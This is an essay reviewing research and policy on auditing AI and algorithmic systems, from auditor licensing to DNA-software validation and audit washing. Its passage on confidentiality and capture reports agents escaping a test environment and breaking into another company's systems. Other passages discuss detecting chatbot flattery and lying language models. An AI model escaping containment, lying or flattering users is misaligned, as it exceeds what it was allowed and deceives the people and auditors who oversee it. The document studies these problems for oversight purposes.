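Accreditation becomes a licence in practice if the law accepts audits only from accredited firms. Such a licence would make it harder for a developer to hire an unqualified or pliable auditor, and the threat of losing it would give auditors a reason to resist pressure from clients. But a strict licence introduced now could exclude small research groups that understand frontier models better than large accounting firms do. It could also entrench today's methods before anyone has agreed on detailed criteria for these audits. Brundage and colleagues warn against locking in immature practices.

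Inspecting finished audits seems more urgent than restricting who may do them. Illinois could register every auditor, let an oversight body use the unredacted evidence to repeat parts of a sample of audits, and bar firms whose work repeatedly fails inspection. The inspections would also show which skills good audits require, and legislators would need to know this before writing a licensing exam. Illinois would first have to change its law, which currently guarantees officials access only to a redacted report.

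## What studies of many audits have found

Researchers have begun to study large numbers of finished audits, although they usually see only the public versions. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 by searching conference proceedings and two research libraries. They also examined audits from journalism, civil society, government, law firms, consultancies and companies, and looked for evidence of what changed afterwards.

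### Which audits led to change

Most of the academic studies examined a specific product, model or algorithm. They typically diagnosed errors or bias, and few included demands for fixes. Only 15 abstracts described "ecosystem" audits, which also examine the people and institutions around a system. A third of these abstracts mentioned accountability, compared with 14% of those describing audits of products and models. Counting words is a crude measure of researchers' aims, but the small number of ecosystem audits suggests academics rarely studied organisational context.

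Journalists' audits had the greatest effect. They helped end the use of an algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients for liver transplants, and contributed to a settlement with the US Justice Department that required Facebook to stop using a targeting tool for housing adverts. Campaigners often succeeded through the courts. In Idaho, for instance, the American Civil Liberties Union won an order stopping welfare cuts that an algorithm had set for people with developmental disabilities. The effects of consultancies' audits were mostly unclear.

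Birhane and colleagues conclude that audits have more effect when they name a target and demand a specific response. This mattered more than whether the auditor worked inside or outside the company, or whether the audit took place before or after launch. The Dutch student-grant case fits this pattern, since the journalists named one agency and one group of students.

However, the comparison probably makes journalists' audits look more successful than they are. The academic sample includes both obscure and famous papers, while the journalism comes from ProPublica and The Markup, two of the most prominent outlets. An investigation that changed nothing is also less likely to become well known. The review is therefore better evidence of how successful audits worked than of how often each kind succeeds. To measure success rates, researchers could list every audit published in one year and check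 two years later what each operator had changed.

Birhane and colleagues warn that a diffuse audit is easy to ignore, but that a narrow one can miss the wider causes of a problem. An auditor can avoid both problems by investigating a whole office and then making precise demands, such as requiring officers to open a claimant's documents before they follow an algorithm's score.

### What auditors said in 2022

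For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) identified 438 people at 189 organisations involved in auditing AI, received 152 survey responses and interviewed leading figures in the field. Fifty-six of the respondents had worked on an audit. Three-quarters of respondents said that regulation of AI audits barely existed. The survey took place before New York began enforcing its hiring law and before the EU's platform audits.

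More auditors examined the system itself than the organisation behind it. In the survey, 78% said they checked a system's accuracy, fairness or statistical soundness, while 52% said they looked at the corporate environment and engineering process. Only 7% used a standardised framework and set of tools.

Of 46 auditors, 19 called it critical to involve the people most at risk of harm, but only two linked to a method that documented such involvement. Others may have involved them under confidentiality agreements. One company's head of internal audit had attended many workshops with stakeholders and had seen them lead to a few product tweaks, but never to a change in a model's code or data.

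Auditors published much less than they thought they should. Most (82%) agreed in principle that at least some documentation should be public. When the researchers asked 43 of them for a link to their audit process, seven linked to any documentation and four linked to results. Several cited agreements with clients as a reason for not sharing.

In the survey, 80% of auditors had recommended at least one change that a client did not make. This is not the share of recommendations that clients rejected, because an auditor whose clients had accepted 99 recommendations and refused one would count towards the 80%. A more informative finding is that 28 of 43 auditors said they needed, and did not get, a commitment to fix problems by a set date. By comparison, 15 lacked access to people who used the system or would use it, and ten lacked access to those who built or deployed it.

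Respondents ranked laws requiring audits above the 12 other options, and accreditation of auditors near the bottom. Among all respondents, 74% rejected the idea that a bias audit could cover only outcomes and not the code and methods behind them, but only 33% of in-house auditors and 38% of independent ones did. Each group of auditors had about a dozen members, so their percentages are rough. Still, the people with the most practical experience seem to have been more comfortable with narrow audits.

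### Audits of how systems fit together

Software that passes every test on its own can still fail when an organisation connects it to something else. Suppose a hospital's records system stores patients' weights in pounds and a new diagnostic tool expects kilograms. The hospital will get wrong diagnoses even though both work correctly. Engineers call this a failure of system integration. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* gives the example of the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had updated the aircraft's control software without adequate review, and pilots had not learned how to counter its errors.

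For this review, published in August 2026, researchers screened 4,259 documents, mostly from searches in November 2024, and kept 58 that mentioned auditing and looked beyond the AI model. These covered connections between parts of one system, between a system and its surroundings, and between separate AI systems. In a hospital, for example, an auditor might check how records reach a diagnostic tool, how doctors use its advice, and what happens when a chatbot's summary of a patient's history feeds into a risk score.

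Even in this selection, 40 of the 58 documents assessed technical performance, and some treated a model's accuracy as the accuracy of the whole system. Only six assessed whether the connected parts were compatible, and only five assessed whether anything was missing. Four assessed oversight, meaning who has the authority to make decisions and whether they use it. In one of those four, researchers examined whether child protection social workers changed their own risk ratings when an algorithm gave a different one.

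The review criticises the field for lacking independent auditors and agreed standards. About three-quarters of the documents took an internal approach, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. The criticism is partly premature, because 38 of the 58 documents proposed a method instead of applying one, so they had no auditor yet. But the comparison with aviation is useful, because aircraft makers must let outside auditors test how components work together, while an organisation that buys an AI model often can't see how the vendor built it. Only a quarter of the documents gave outside vendors any part in the audit.

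### DNA software that meets its standard

Forensic laboratories in the United States have a published standard for auditing software that helps them analyse DNA from crime scenes. A sample may contain DNA from several people. An analyst estimates how many, enters that number and other settings, and the software calculates a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means that the DNA results are 1,000 times more likely if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unknown person did.

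The leading product, STRmix, has been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide, according to its developers. A laboratory must do a validation study before it uses such software in real cases. A board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published the standard for these studies, ASB 018, in 2020.

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, published in April 2026, compared the standard with five validation reports on STRmix from laboratories in New York City, Colorado, Florida and Maryland. It concluded that all five reports could count as compliant, but that each left important questions unanswered.

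| What the standard requires | What a report contained | Question left open |
|---|---|---|
| "Address" accuracy and error rates | Maryland called its results expected, with up to 16% false negatives | What rate would have been too high? |
| Evaluate the settings that users enter | Florida and Maryland measured error rates using the true number of contributors | How often is the result wrong when the analyst misjudges the number? |
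| Test samples like those in real cases | All five tested accuracy only on DNA from one person | How accurate is the software on simple two-person mixtures? |
| Perform "sufficient" studies | To see whether repeated runs agreed, Maryland used one four-person sample; New York used eight samples in 2021 | Was either number enough? |
| Document the study | Reports described samples as "varying" in their amounts of DNA | Could anyone else repeat the test? |

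Analysts often misjudge how many people contributed to a DNA mixture. In New York's 2021 study, they underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and the software then missed some people whose DNA was present. The laboratory argued that a trained analyst would notice odd results and correct them, but it had not tested whether analysts do. Studies that give the software the true number show how it performs with information that analysts don't have in real cases.

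None of the five reports said which kinds of sample the software should not analyse, which is a more serious gap. ASB 018 describes finding a system's limitations as a purpose of validation but does not explicitly require a laboratory to write them down. Federal courts have excluded DNA results in at least two cases because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had validated. If a laboratory states no range, a defence lawyer will find it much harder to argue that a sample fell outside it.

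The standard is also unclear about who must do the work. According to the memo that opens Colorado's report, the organisation behind STRmix submitted the summary and data files. If its employees also chose the settings, the study did not show how Colorado's own analysts would perform.

The researchers read the standard as permissively as they could, and an accreditation body might be stricter. They had only five of perhaps 100 American reports, three of them older than the standard, and only Maryland's claimed to comply with it. Two members of the team often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software. The team did not test the software or re-examine any convictions, so the study shows that the standard permits weak validation but does not show that courts have received wrong results.

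Much of this would be easy to fix. The standard could require laboratories to state beforehand which samples they will analyse and what error rates they will accept, to use their own analysts' estimates in the tests, and to publish limits based on the failures they find. Each laboratory could still choose limits that suit its work.

### Whether querying a system is enough

The DNA reports show how little a document can reveal about performance. Casper and colleagues warn about the opposite approach, in which auditors only query a system and record its answers. No one can try every possible input to an AI system, so an auditor may miss a rare but dangerous failure. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

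Auditors with access to a model's internals can run different tests. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. Queries can produce examples of flattery, but finding none is only weak evidence that the chatbot doesn't adapt. Finding no trace of a user's politics in the model's internal activity is stronger evidence, though Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for reading this activity are imperfect. Auditors who can retrain a model can also check whether a few new examples undo its safety training.

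Auditors can use documents to answer other questions, such as whose data the developer used and what it did when its own tests found a problem. But to learn what staff do with the output, auditors still need evidence from the operator, such as the training podcast and interviews in the Dutch probation inspection.

Cen and Alur think auditors need at least query access but often don't need full access. Developers can train very different models on the same data, so an auditor who studies only the data cannot tell how the finished model behaves, whereas queries test it directly. Cen and Alur add that software responds to a test as it would to a real user, while a recruiter who knows an auditor is watching may act differently.

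That last argument holds only if nobody interferes with the answers. A company could recognise an auditor's query about a female applicant and return the model's answer for a similar man. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen (who had defended queries in 2024) and Ho tested whether an auditor could detect this substitution. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model's internals the networks could see, how many queries they could make and how much computing power they had.

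| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the gap between two groups' average scores | 1,650 small models | More queries and computing power |
| Detect substituted answers | 1,500 small models | Access to internals |
| Detect lies | Four large language models | Access to one internal layer; more queries and computing power helped modestly |

When the simulated auditors faced kinds of lies they had not trained on, more access to the model sometimes did not help them, but more computing power still did.

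The result on group gaps makes sense, because small samples make estimates of the gaps uncertain, and seeing the model's internals would do little to reduce that uncertainty.

The small models had only five inputs and ran on artificial data, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to commercial systems. The experiment also left out documents and staff. It still suggests that regulators should first decide what auditors must find out and then grant the access needed.

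### Confidentiality and capture

Companies have to protect trade secrets and the personal information in records of real decisions, and even a model's answers to queries can help a competitor copy it.

But protecting data can also make an audit unreliable. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of software that predicts reoffending and healthcare coverage. Common ways of reducing or anonymising individual records could increase errors so much that the findings became unreliable, even for one of the simplest auditing tasks, comparing outcomes between groups. A company could therefore hand over data in good faith and still make a sound audit impossible.

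Casper and colleagues propose ways to protect a company's secrets without withholding evidence from auditors. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, then have the company run them on the real model and data. Contracts could also hold auditors responsible for leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

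These arrangements do not prevent capture, in which auditors come to serve the interests of the company they are supposed to check. Evaluators who depend on a company for access, as METR does, are especially at risk. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of evaluators embedded in companies with a larger group of outsiders who are more independent but see less.

Working inside a company does not guarantee good access either. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only external investigation. They could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. Investigators in this position face the pressures of working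 inside a company but have less access than insiders.

Using both kinds of auditor is probably the best protection. Embedded auditors could examine the algorithm's internals while outside auditors get enough queries and data to check the most important results. If the two groups disagree, a regulator would know which results to investigate.

### Audit washing

"Audit washing" means using a weak audit to give false reassurance about a system.

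One of the best-known disputes involves HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates. HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit one of its assessments and set the scope of the audit itself. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and objected that people had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to read the full report. HireVue later stopped analysing candidates' faces, but a privacy group had already complained to the Federal Trade Commission, so it is unclear how much the audit contributed.

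Its competitor pymetrics was more open. Outside researchers examined its code, tested the software on deliberately biased data and published their methods and results. The company marketed this as a "third-party audit", although it had paid for the work and several of its employees were co-authors. Costanza-Chock and colleagues report that many researchers objected in an open letter. The audit may have been technically sound, but the label made it look more independent than it was.

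The DNA study gives evidence that institutions rely on such assurances. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, a federal court found that the DNA software complied with the relevant standards, including one from the board that issued ASB 018, and counted this in favour of admitting the results. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* reports that a laboratory can meet ASB 018 without defining an acceptable error rate. Judges may therefore treat compliance as a sign of quality even though the standard does not ensure that quality. This does not show that the validation in *Anderson* was weak or that the DNA evidence was wrong.

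Audit washing requires both a weak or misdescribed audit and people who trust it too much. There is good evidence that such audits exist, and some vendors have made sweeping marketing claims about their New York bias audits. There is much less evidence on how many people believe these claims. Researchers could test this by giving hiring managers or judges the same description of a tool, along with a rigorous audit, a superficial one or none. If the superficial audit raised their confidence as much as the rigorous one did, companies would have little reason to pay for a rigorous one.
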